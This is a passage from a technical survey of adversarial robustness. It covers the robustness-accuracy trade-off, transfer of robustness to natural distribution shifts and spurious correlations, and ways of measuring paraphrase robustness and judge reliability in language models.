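If realistic images fill only a small part of pixel space, it matters whether an attack stays inside that part. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) treats realistic images as lying on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and approximates it with a generative model where it is unknown. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold. A search restricted to the manifold also found adversarial examples, and robustness to these was closely related to generalisation. Training on them improved accuracy on new data.

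This makes sense because an on-manifold adversarial example whose true label hasn't changed is a realistic input that the classifier gets wrong. Removing such errors should lower the clean error if the inputs are common enough. Errors off the manifold don't affect the clean error. In the threshold example, suppose the perfect classifier outputs 0 for every input above 10. Its clean error is still zero, but an attacker can also fool it on inputs from 9.5 to 10, which raises its adversarial risk from 0.10 to 0.15. Correcting the outputs above 10 would remove this extra risk without reducing accuracy.

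The same paper found evidence that, for a fixed network architecture, better generalisation from more training data doesn't reduce robustness to ordinary attacks. Comparing different architectures can give the opposite impression. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve to the ℓ∞ change needed to make a network predict the class it had considered least likely:

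distance = 0.085 + 0.043·ln(1 − accuracy).

The curve gives a distance of about 0.046 at 60% accuracy and only 0.016 at 80%. But the networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the curve does not show that raising the accuracy of one network would make it less robust. The test also checks for a change to one particular prediction, which is narrower than checking for any error within the same distance.

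### A cost that comes from too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues looked for a trade-off where none of the reasons above apply. They assumed that perturbations never change the true label and that the model can represent a perfectly accurate and robust predictor. Even then, adding correctly labelled examples to a small training set can make predictions worse.

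Their simplest case is linear regression with three coefficients and no noise. Many sets of coefficients fit the data, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, θ). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), so the learner finds θ and sets the other two coefficients to 0.

Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value of 1 requires the first two coefficients to add up to 1, and the shortest solution is 0.5 for each. This halves the error in the first coefficient but creates an error of 0.5 in the second, which had been right. The expected squared error rises if the second feature varies much more than the first. With independent, zero-mean features of variances 1 and 10, it rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

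The problem disappears when the training data cover every direction, since the correct coefficients are then the only solution. It also can't occur if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because the learner's bias toward short solutions then matches what the error measures.

Robust self-training uses unlabelled data to reduce the problem:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
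2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss for clean inputs and another for perturbed ones.

The ordinary model's labels keep the new model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on realistic inputs, and the loss on perturbed inputs makes the new model stable. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the new model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that its adversarial error equals its clean error. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that the method removes most of the trade-off in a curve-fitting problem where the true function is a staircase.

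The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but the method also helped on CIFAR-10. With 500,000 unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, or 96.4% when it also used the unlabelled images. The second figure is the fairer comparison, and PGD training with the same images was still 4.6 percentage points below it.

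The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

Evidence conflicts on how the loss of accuracy changes with the amount of labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrinks on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when data are scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduces it when data are plentiful. Both patterns may be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which the accuracy loss from resisting weak attacks first rises with the sample size and then falls to zero. For attacks strong enough to change the true label,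 some loss remains even with unlimited data.

### The gap in current networks

The identity from the TRADES paper also applies to published accuracies, because the boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The table applies it to CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The first five rows are from Raghunathan and colleagues, who used a 20-step gradient attack. The last row is the most robust network on RobustBench in July 2026, tested with the stronger AutoAttack.

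| Network | Clean error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2020 | 4.8% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| PGD training, 2020 | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES, 2020 | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% |
| Robust self-training with PGD, 2020 | 8.2% | 33.3% | 41.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES, 2020 | 10.3% | 26.6% | 36.9% |
| Most robust on RobustBench, 2026 | 6.4% | 18.3% | 24.7% |

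The boundary errors may be underestimates, because attacks can miss errors. Still, the 2026 network has a lower clean error and a lower boundary error than any of the robust networks from 2020. Networks have therefore become both more robust and more accurate, which would be impossible if the trade-off between the two were fixed.

For a given architecture and dataset, making a network robust still lowers its accuracy considerably. In the *PRBench* results, PGD training reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 percentage points. The leaderboard doesn't give such a comparison for its best network, so we can't infer from the 6.4% how much accuracy that network lost by being robust.

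It is also unclear how far the 24.7% could fall. CIFAR-10 pictures are far enough apart that a classifier could have no adversarial risk on the dataset itself. But people would correctly label only about 90% of the attacked pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, because some attacks had changed what the pictures showed. These findings are compatible because a classifier that had stored the whole dataset could match each attacked picture to its original, even where the picture now looks like something else. That would lower the corrupted-instance risk without making the classifier any better at recognising objects.

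### Results by definition of an error

If the input determines the true label, the perfect classifier has zero clean error and zero error-region risk. Under the error-region definition, robustness can then reduce accuracy only because there is too little training data or the model can't represent the true rule. Under the corrupted-instance definition, perturbations that change the true label can also make robustness reduce accuracy.

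| Result | Definition | Does robustness cost accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' stripes | Corrupted instance | Yes, because every input can cross into a stripe with the other label |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Corrupted instance | Yes, even with unlimited data |
| Yang and colleagues | Corrupted instance | Not necessarily, if classes are more than 2ε apart |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, Pydi and Jog | Corrupted instance | Only if the most accurate classifier does not have the lowest adversarial risk |
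| Diochnos and colleagues | Error region | No, the guaranteed damage shrinks as clean error falls |
| *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* | Either, if perturbations preserve the label | Not for on-manifold examples, where training improved accuracy |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Either, since perturbations preserve the label | It can with little data, but not in the limit of unlimited data |
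| *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* | Prediction change to a chosen class | More accurate networks were less robust, but the comparison does not isolate the cause |

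## Whether adversarial robustness carries over to natural distribution shifts

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy concerns a single data distribution, but a deployed network has to work on a different one. Many people hope that adversarial robustness will help there too. Whether it does depends on the kind of shift.

### Kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Three kinds of shift come up most often:

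- **Covariate shift** changes how common each input is, P(x), but not which labels go with a given input, P(y|x).
- **Label shift** changes how common each label is, P(y), but not the distribution of inputs within a label, P(x|y).
- **Correlation shift** changes how strongly the label goes together with a feature that doesn't determine it. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, a network may learn to recognise the water and then fail on a duck on a lawn.

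Suppose the threshold classifier receives inputs spread evenly from 4 to 8 after deployment. This is a covariate shift, because the correct label still switches at 5. The classifier mislabels inputs from 5 to 6, which now make up a quarter of the total, so its error rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The share of inputs with label 1 also rises, from 50% to 75%. A pure label shift of that size would make all inputs from 5 upward 1.5 times as common and raise the error only to 0.15.

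The categories can overlap. If the input fully determines the label, a correlation shift is also a covariate shift, because it only makes some combinations of bird and background more common.

Benchmarks also differ in where their shifted data comes from. Common corruptions are synthetic changes to existing pictures. ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression to ImageNet pictures. Natural-shift benchmarks use unmodified pictures from another source.

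### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

A more accurate network usually does better on shifted data too, even if nobody did anything to make it robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separate the two effects. They fit a curve β to networks with ordinary training, which predicts accuracy after the shift from clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is

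ρ(f) = accuracy after the shift − β(clean accuracy).

On most of their datasets, the curve is a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, ln(a/(1 − a)), and a network on that line has ρ = 0.

Effective robustness ρ can be positive even when a method lowers accuracy under the shift, because the method may also have lowered clean accuracy a lot. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness τ, which is accuracy under the shift with the method minus accuracy without it. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

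In the threshold example, the ordinary classifiers are those that switch somewhere between 5 and 8. On inputs from 4 to 8, each one's error is 2.5 times its clean error, so β(a) = 1 − 2.5·(1 − a). The table compares the usual classifier with one that switches correctly at 5 but outputs 0 again from 9 upward.

| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial risk | Error on inputs from 4 to 8 | Effective robustness |
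|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Switches at 5, outputs 0 from 9 upward | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The classifier with the higher adversarial risk makes no mistakes after the shift, because none of the new inputs fall in the region where it is wrong.

The guarantee from adversarial risk doesn't cover this shift. Inputs near 0 have to move to at least 4, so the W∞ distance between the two input distributions is 4, eight times the perturbation limit of 0.5. If labels must stay fixed, the distance is infinite, because the proportion of inputs with label 1 has changed. The μ/R bound for average shifts fails for the same reason.

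### Shifts where adversarial training helps

The guarantee from adversarial risk covers only shifts that move each input by at most ε and keep its label. Few realistic changes are that small. For example, brightening a picture by a tenth of the full scale changes its colour values by about 25/255, which is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

Adversarial training may still help outside its perturbation set. In Hanselle and colleagues' experiments, training on worst-case perturbations helped against most kinds of corruption, but not against fog.

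The most extensive evidence on natural shifts comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Two of their datasets consist of video frames. They measure clean accuracy on one frame from each video, and accuracy after the shift on the worst prediction among neighbouring frames that people judge to be similar. This is close to an adversarial test, except that the perturbations come from the video itself. Another dataset, ImageNet-R, contains artistic renditions.

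| Shift | Adversarially trained networks | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | Average | 6.7 points | −8.5 points (ResNet-50 models) |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | Average | 4.9 points | −0.7 points (ResNet-50 models) |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | One PGD-trained network with feature denoising | 22.7 points | 5.7 points |

On video frames, the adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy than their clean accuracy predicts, but their clean accuracy is so much lower that the ordinary networks still classify more of the worst frames correctly. The ImageNet-R result is better evidence that robustness carries over because both numbers are positive, though it comes from a single network whose architecture also differs from the usual one.

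There was no such benefit on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set. Across models with a robustness method or extra training data, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05 for robustness to PGD attacks and 0.24 for robustness to common corruptions. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, was a better predictor, but training on those corruptions didn't produce effective robustness.

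Training on more data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it didn't help reliably. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points. Training on random subsets of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so the number of images alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

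### Why an attacker can make spurious features attractive

Adversarial training can also make a network worse under correlation shift. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how this happens in linear regression. The outcome is Y = θ*·x + W, where W is normal noise and the inputs x are normally distributed with covariance Σ. The true weights θ* are nonzero only for core features. The other features are spurious: they correlate with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known.

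A model with weights θ makes an error e = Y − θ·x, and an attacker may add any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε to the input. The expected squared error under attack has a closed form:

1. The attacker can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖_q in either direction, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The best attack moves it away from Y, so the size of the error grows from |e| to |e| + ε‖θ‖_q.
2. Squaring this and averaging gives E[e²] + 2ε‖θ‖_q·E|e| + ε²‖θ‖_q².
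3. The error e is normal with mean 0 and variance σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + Var(W), so E|e| = √(2/π)·σ.

The result is

adversarial loss = σ² + 2·√(2/π)·ε·σ·‖θ‖_q + ε²·‖θ‖_q².

Ordinary training minimises only σ², and the true weights achieve that minimum. Adversarial training also penalises a large ‖θ‖_q, which is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2, and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞.

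In an extreme case, a core feature has variance 1 and true weight 1, and a spurious feature is an exact copy of it in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit equally well. In the last row of the table, the copy is three times as large as the core feature, so a weight of 1/3 on the copy fits the training data without the core feature. The last column gives the increase in squared error if the spurious feature becomes independent of the core feature but keeps its variance.

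| Weights (core, spurious) | Norm for ℓ1 attack | Norm for ℓ2 attack | Norm for ℓ∞ attack | Extra error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1/3), copy three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, spreading the weight over both features helps because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. But if the spurious feature is on a larger scale, the same ε changes it proportionally less, and relying on it helps under ℓ∞ too. After the shift, the model in the last row does worse than one that always predicts 0, whose squared error is only 1 higher than that of the true weights.

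Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with imperfect correlations when they minimised the adversarial loss for five features, two of them core. As ε grew under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the spurious features' share of the squared weights increased. Under ℓ∞, it increased only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they then broke the correlations with random noise, models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable to the change than models that used only the core ones.

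The formula is exact, but the pattern comes from solving it for particular covariance matrices. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and a clean separation between core and spurious features. That separation holds reasonably well for an object's background but may not hold for its colour.

### Twenty networks on five benchmarks

To see whether this happens in image classifiers, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used two architectures (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two norms, and five attack limits for each norm, from 0.25 to 5 for ℓ2 and from 0.5/255 to 8/255 for ℓ∞. They compared these networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture.

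| Benchmark | Measure | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Accuracy on objects in people's homes, divided by ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |
| RIVAL10 | Harm from noise on the object, relative to noise on the background | Lower as ε grows | Lower as ε grows |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | The same for core and spurious regions | Lower as ε grows | No such decrease |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own class | Larger loss in 9 of 10 networks | Larger loss in 5 of 10 networks |
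| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when bird and background don't match | Larger loss in 10 of 10 networks | Larger loss in 6 of 10 networks |

On ImageNet-9, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, while the one trained against ℓ2 changes of length 5 lost 18.9%. For Waterbirds, only a new final layer was trained on the networks' fixed features, using data in which 95% of the birds had the matching background.

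ImageNet-C served as a control because noise and blur damage both the object and the background, leaving the correlation between them intact. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for all the networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural distribution shifts specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

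The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy doesn't fully control for clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 changes of length 5 has a clean accuracy of 56%, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Suppose a shift lowers every network's accuracy by 1.5 on the logit scale. The ordinary network then falls to 41% and the adversarially trained one to 22%, which gives ratios of 0.54 and 0.39, although both have an effective robustness of zero. The tests that change only the background are more convincing.

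Even those tests gave mixed results for ℓ∞ training. In further tests on a wider ResNet-50, some ℓ∞-trained networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the ordinary network did. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this.

They also tested the reverse effect, whether a spurious feature can make a network more robust to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures, mostly red for five of the classes and green for the other five, and trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliable the tint was, the higher the accuracy under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255 limit on attacks, so attacks could hardly hide it. Other spurious features may well make networks vulnerable.

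### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) looks for conditions under which the trade-off disappears. In its main model, the label y is −1 or 1, and there are two normally distributed features. The core feature has mean μ₁y. The spurious feature has mean μ₂y with probability ζ and −μ₂y otherwise, so ζ measures how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label. The separability of a feature is m = μ²/variance, and a higher value makes the feature easier to classify.

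Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. They replace it with a two-stage procedure:

1. Fit the most accurate linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Move every training input by ε in the direction that most lowers this classifier's score for the correct label, then fit a second classifier to the moved inputs.

They compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half of the time. If τ is the relative weight that the first classifier gives to the spurious feature, its accuracy is

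Φ((m₁ ± τm₂)/√(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

with a plus sign for inputs whose spurious feature agrees with the label and a minus sign for the rest. Here m₁ and m₂ are the separabilities of the core and spurious features. Relying on the spurious feature thus helps one group and hurts the other, which is rare in training but makes up half of the test data.

With ε = 0.01, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to classify than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could reduce accuracy. ℓ2 perturbations had no consistent region of improvement.

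A least-squares classifier makes the reason easier to see. Its weight on each feature is proportional to the average of y times the feature, divided by the feature's variance within a class. That average is μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one. An ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts ε from both, so the smaller of the two loses the larger fraction. The classifier therefore relies less on the spurious feature if

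(2ζ − 1)·μ₂ < μ₁.

An ℓ2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If both features have the same amount of noise, the perturbation always reduces the spurious feature by a smaller fraction than the other, so the model relies on the spurious feature more.

The table shows the weight on the spurious feature relative to the core feature for such a classifier, with accuracy on balanced test data in brackets. The noise has variance 1, and ε is 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.1√2 for ℓ2, the scaling that Wang, Pan and Wang use.

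| Setting | Clean training | ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate correlation (ζ = 0.75), μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1 | 0.286 (82.3%) | 0.254 (82.7%) | 0.305 (82.0%) |
| Strong correlation (ζ = 0.95), μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1 | 0.378 (96.1%) | 0.354 (96.3%) | 0.382 (96.1%) |
| Strong correlation (ζ = 0.95), μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 | 1.023 (60.8%) | 1.073 (60.1%) | 1.071 (60.1%) |

The same condition reconciles the two papers. When the correlation is almost perfect, 2ζ − 1 is close to 1, and the condition reduces to Moayeri and colleagues' rule that ℓ∞ training favours the spurious feature if its scale is larger than the core feature's. At ζ = 0.75, its scale has to be more than twice the core feature's.

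Scale is different from separability, though, because multiplying a feature and its noise by 10 leaves separability unchanged but makes a perturbation of size ε a tenth as large relative to the feature. Separability affects how much the classifier relies on a feature, while scale affects how much of the feature an attack can remove. Wang, Pan and Wang keep the noise variance at 1 in their comparisons, so a more separable feature also has a larger scale.

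The experiments use two-dimensional synthetic data and a linear classifier. Attacking the current model at every training step gave the same pattern as the two-stage procedure. But with larger perturbations, the two-stage procedure can reverse the spurious feature's relationship with the label. At ζ = 0.6 and μ₂ = 1, the feature's average agreement with the label is only 0.2, so an ℓ∞ shift of 0.3 makes it negative, and a least-squares classifier would learn to give the feature a weight with the wrong sign.

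The explanation is still a hypothesis for photographs. It would account for the mixed ℓ∞ results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, but Wang, Pan and Wang point out that feature separability is hard to measure in real data. A practitioner can't yet use the condition to predict whether adversarial training will help at a new hospital.

### Posterior agreement as an alternative to accuracy

All of these comparisons rely on accuracy, which requires labels for the shifted data and ignores how confident the predictions are. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy also lacks a theoretical justification as a measure of robustness under covariate shift. Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares a model's class probabilities for an original input x with those for its shifted version x′. Apart from a constant, it is

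max over β ≥ 0 of the average over pairs of ln Σₖ p_β(k|x)·p_β(k|x′).

β multiplies all the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities p_β (it isn't Taori and colleagues' baseline). The sum is the probability that two labels, one drawn from p_β for x and the other from p_β for x′, are the same. A large β makes all the predictions more confident, which raises the measure for pairs that agree and lowers it sharply for pairs that don't, so the best β balances these two effects.

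For example, suppose there are ten pairs and two classes, and in nine pairs the correct class leads by 2 both before and after the shift. If its lead in the tenth pair falls from 1 to −1, the posterior agreement is −0.19. If that lead falls from 3 to −3, the posterior agreement is −0.44. Accuracy drops from 100% to 90% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the mild failure from the confident one.

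Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on adversarial attacks and on domain generalisation, where a model trained on some data sources has to work on another. They report that it distinguished between models better than accuracy-based measures did and that it needed no labels.

Posterior agreement still measures stability, so a classifier that always gives the same label can reach the highest possible value, and researchers also have to report clean accuracy. The formula also needs pairs of inputs. A corruption benchmark provides them automatically, but a new hospital has different patients, so someone has to decide which old and new images to compare.

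### Evidence from large models

CLIP has much higher effective robustness than the networks of 2020, but the amount depends on its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization (2024)* trained CLIP models on different subsets of the data. Their effective robustness varied greatly on renditions and sketches but hardly at all on shifts between ordinary photographs. This suggests that some of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles comes from having seen those styles in training. Such exposure can't be the whole explanation, because *Feature contamination (2024)* cites controlled experiments in which CLIP kept much of its robustness when trained without images similar to the test sets.

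Most of the newest tests report raw accuracy instead. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) generates pictures that put a known object in an unusual context, such as a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup. An object detector checks that the object is still there, and the procedure keeps the picture that is hardest for a ResNet-50 to classify. Over three rounds, the accuracy of other, mostly stronger vision models fell by about 45%. Vision-language models lost about 23% on questions about pictures. The drop fits the evidence on correlation shift, because these pictures break the usual link between object and background. It is larger than an average change of context would cause, because the procedure selects hard cases.

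*VLM-RobustBench (2026)* found that vision-language models' robustness to image corruptions does not simply increase with their number of parameters. Ordinary performance may be a better predictor, at least for another kind of robustness. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance (2026)*, it explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently models answered equivalent versions of the same question. This is another reason to control for ordinary performance.

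*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether adversarial robustness carries over to natural distribution shifts. Among 22 vision-language models, it compares standard CLIP with versions fine-tuned to resist adversarial attack. The fine-tuned versions had comparable accuracy on ImageNet but did worse on two other sets of images. Their accuracy was 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached.

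The ImageNet-A result may be due to differences in clean accuracy. Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, those more accurate than a ResNet-50 gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for every extra point on ImageNet. If CLIP models behave similarly, a difference of one or two points in clean accuracy could account for a large difference on ImageNet-A. To rule this out, Jia and colleagues would need a baseline fitted to many CLIP models without adversarial fine-tuning, which they don't provide.

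## Stating the objectives for language models and learning agents

The experiments on natural distribution shift used images, and most had a fixed list of labels. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and usually generates free-form text. The perturbation set therefore needs a new definition, because a sentence has no obvious ε-ball around it, and so does the test for errors, because a question can have many correct answers.

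### Perturbation sets for text

| Perturbation set | Closest counterpart for images or bit strings | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of edits to characters or tokens | Hamming ball | Whether the edits keep the meaning |
| Format changes, such as "Option 1:" to "Option i):" | A fixed list of corruptions | Whether the list covers the formats people use |
| Paraphrases | All perturbations that preserve the label | Whether a paraphrase asks the same thing, and which ones are missing |
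| Noise added to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model | ε-ball or box | Whether any text produces the altered numbers |

A limit on the number of edits defines an exact set of inputs, but inputs in that set can have different correct answers. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer, while a paraphrase that replaces nearly every word may leave the answer unchanged.

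*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that Llama-2-13b-chat can get twice the reward on the best of several prompts equivalent in meaning as on the worst. It also describes how hard the worst paraphrase is to find. Searching among embeddings is easier because we can measure distances between them and compute gradients, but the search may end at a point that no text produces, much like an off-manifold image.

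### What replaces the label

Let A(x) be the set of acceptable responses to a prompt x. A response to an altered prompt x′ is an error under the corrupted-instance definition if it is not in A(x), and under the error-region definition if it is not in A(x′). The two definitions agree when x′ is a true paraphrase of x, but not when the alteration changes "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The prediction-change definition doesn't use A, but applying it to free text requires deciding when two responses count as the same.

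In practice, A comes from one of three sources:

- **A reference answer.** A person or a model decides whether the response agrees with it.
- **A requirement that a program can check**, such as a minimum number of words.
- **A rule about permitted behaviour.** Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score customer-service agents by the share of tasks without a violation, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. An agent that does nothing may break no rule, so this score has the same weakness as the stability score of a constant classifier. It needs a separate requirement that the agent completes its tasks.

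Stability and correctness are also distinct properties for language models. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often a paraphrase changes the model's answer.

### Whether the judge is robust

Another language model, called the judge, often decides whether a response is acceptable. Its verdicts can depend on how its own instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the term "paraphrastic robustness" for the requirement that equivalent instructions yield consistent judgements.

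*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how much rewording an instruction changes the verdicts of 25 language-model judges on 880 items. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across wordings. If a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time on the same prompt and 90% across wordings, the effect is 5 percentage points. The subtraction avoids counting ordinary randomness as sensitivity to wording.

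Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The drop was largest for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the drop on the next most affected task. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time, because a very noisy judge has little agreement left to lose and can look stable.

This is a prediction-change measure, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect score. It also assumes that the two instructions ask for the same judgement. Automatic checks confirmed that the instructions allow the same answers and don't reverse the meaning of "yes", but can't confirm that they are fully equivalent. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) adds a test that a judge would fail if it always gave the same verdict. It alters some responses so that the correct verdict changes, and others only in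 layout or wording, so that the verdict should stay the same.

Judge errors matter most when every response has to pass. If a judge independently rejects each good response with probability 2%, a perfect assistant passes ten out of ten only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. A judge can also fail under distribution shift, as Hanselle and colleagues' reward model did on harmlessness.

### Average scores and all-must-pass scores

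Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's prompt robustness as its accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. This is an average-case measure. An agent that completes tasks 1 to 80 out of 100 with the original wording and tasks 21 to 100 with a paraphrase scores 1, although it completes only 60 tasks under both wordings. The 15 models they tested differed substantially even on this lenient measure, while most coped well with tool failures and changed data formats.

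*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, reliable@k, which is the share of test cases in which the model satisfies the requirements of all k related prompts. A program, not a judge, checks the requirements. The table shows the results for GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested.

| Prompts that must all pass | GPT-5 |
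|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% |
| Original and three versions with an extra, unscored requirement | 86.5% |
| Original and three versions with a changed task or requirement | 88.7% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

Only the rephrasings test robustness to wording alone. Adding prompts can lower the score but never raise it, so a score means little unless it is reported with k and the type of change. The score is also an upper bound on accuracy under the worst paraphrase, because the test covers only three rephrasings per case.

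A language model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so the objective needs a choice of quantifier over runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four simple, related prompts, with six runs per prompt. If c of the six responses are correct, the estimated chance that four runs all succeed is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five correct responses, single-run accuracy is 83%, but the estimated chance of four successes is 5/15 = 33%. For a family of four such prompts, the estimated chance that all 16 runs succeed, with four runs per prompt, is about 1.2%.

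The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single runs. On average, they had an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 runs in a family right. If errors were independent, 97% accuracy would give only a 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% chance, so the failures must be concentrated in some families.

These figures don't estimate the effect of typical rewording, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of their calibration models fail, and some variants have a different correct answer from the original. People answered the original prompts correctly 90.8% of the time, so the models' single-run accuracy is not low by human standards.

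### A certificate for random prompt changes

Test scores cover only the prompts in the test. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) instead try to guarantee correct answers under random changes that don't alter the prompt's meaning. These changes either reformat the prompt or insert typing errors, markup or invisible characters. The theory treats both kinds as a random vector δ added to the model's internal representation x.

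The analysis identifies a problem called perturbation-induced bias. For an internal output M, this is the average shift that the noise δ causes, E[M(x + δ)] − M(x). It can be nonzero even if the noise averages zero. For example, if M(x) = max(0, x) and δ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, then at x = 0, M is 0 without noise but averages 0.5 with it.

If the bias is at most C in size and the variance of the shift is at most V, then with probability at least 1 − φ, one random change to each of m inputs shifts no output by more than

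C + √(V·m/φ).

Reducing the variance alone can't bring this bound below C, so Zhou and colleagues estimate the bias from pairs of clean and altered prompts and subtract it. Their method doesn't require knowing the correct answers or retraining the whole model.

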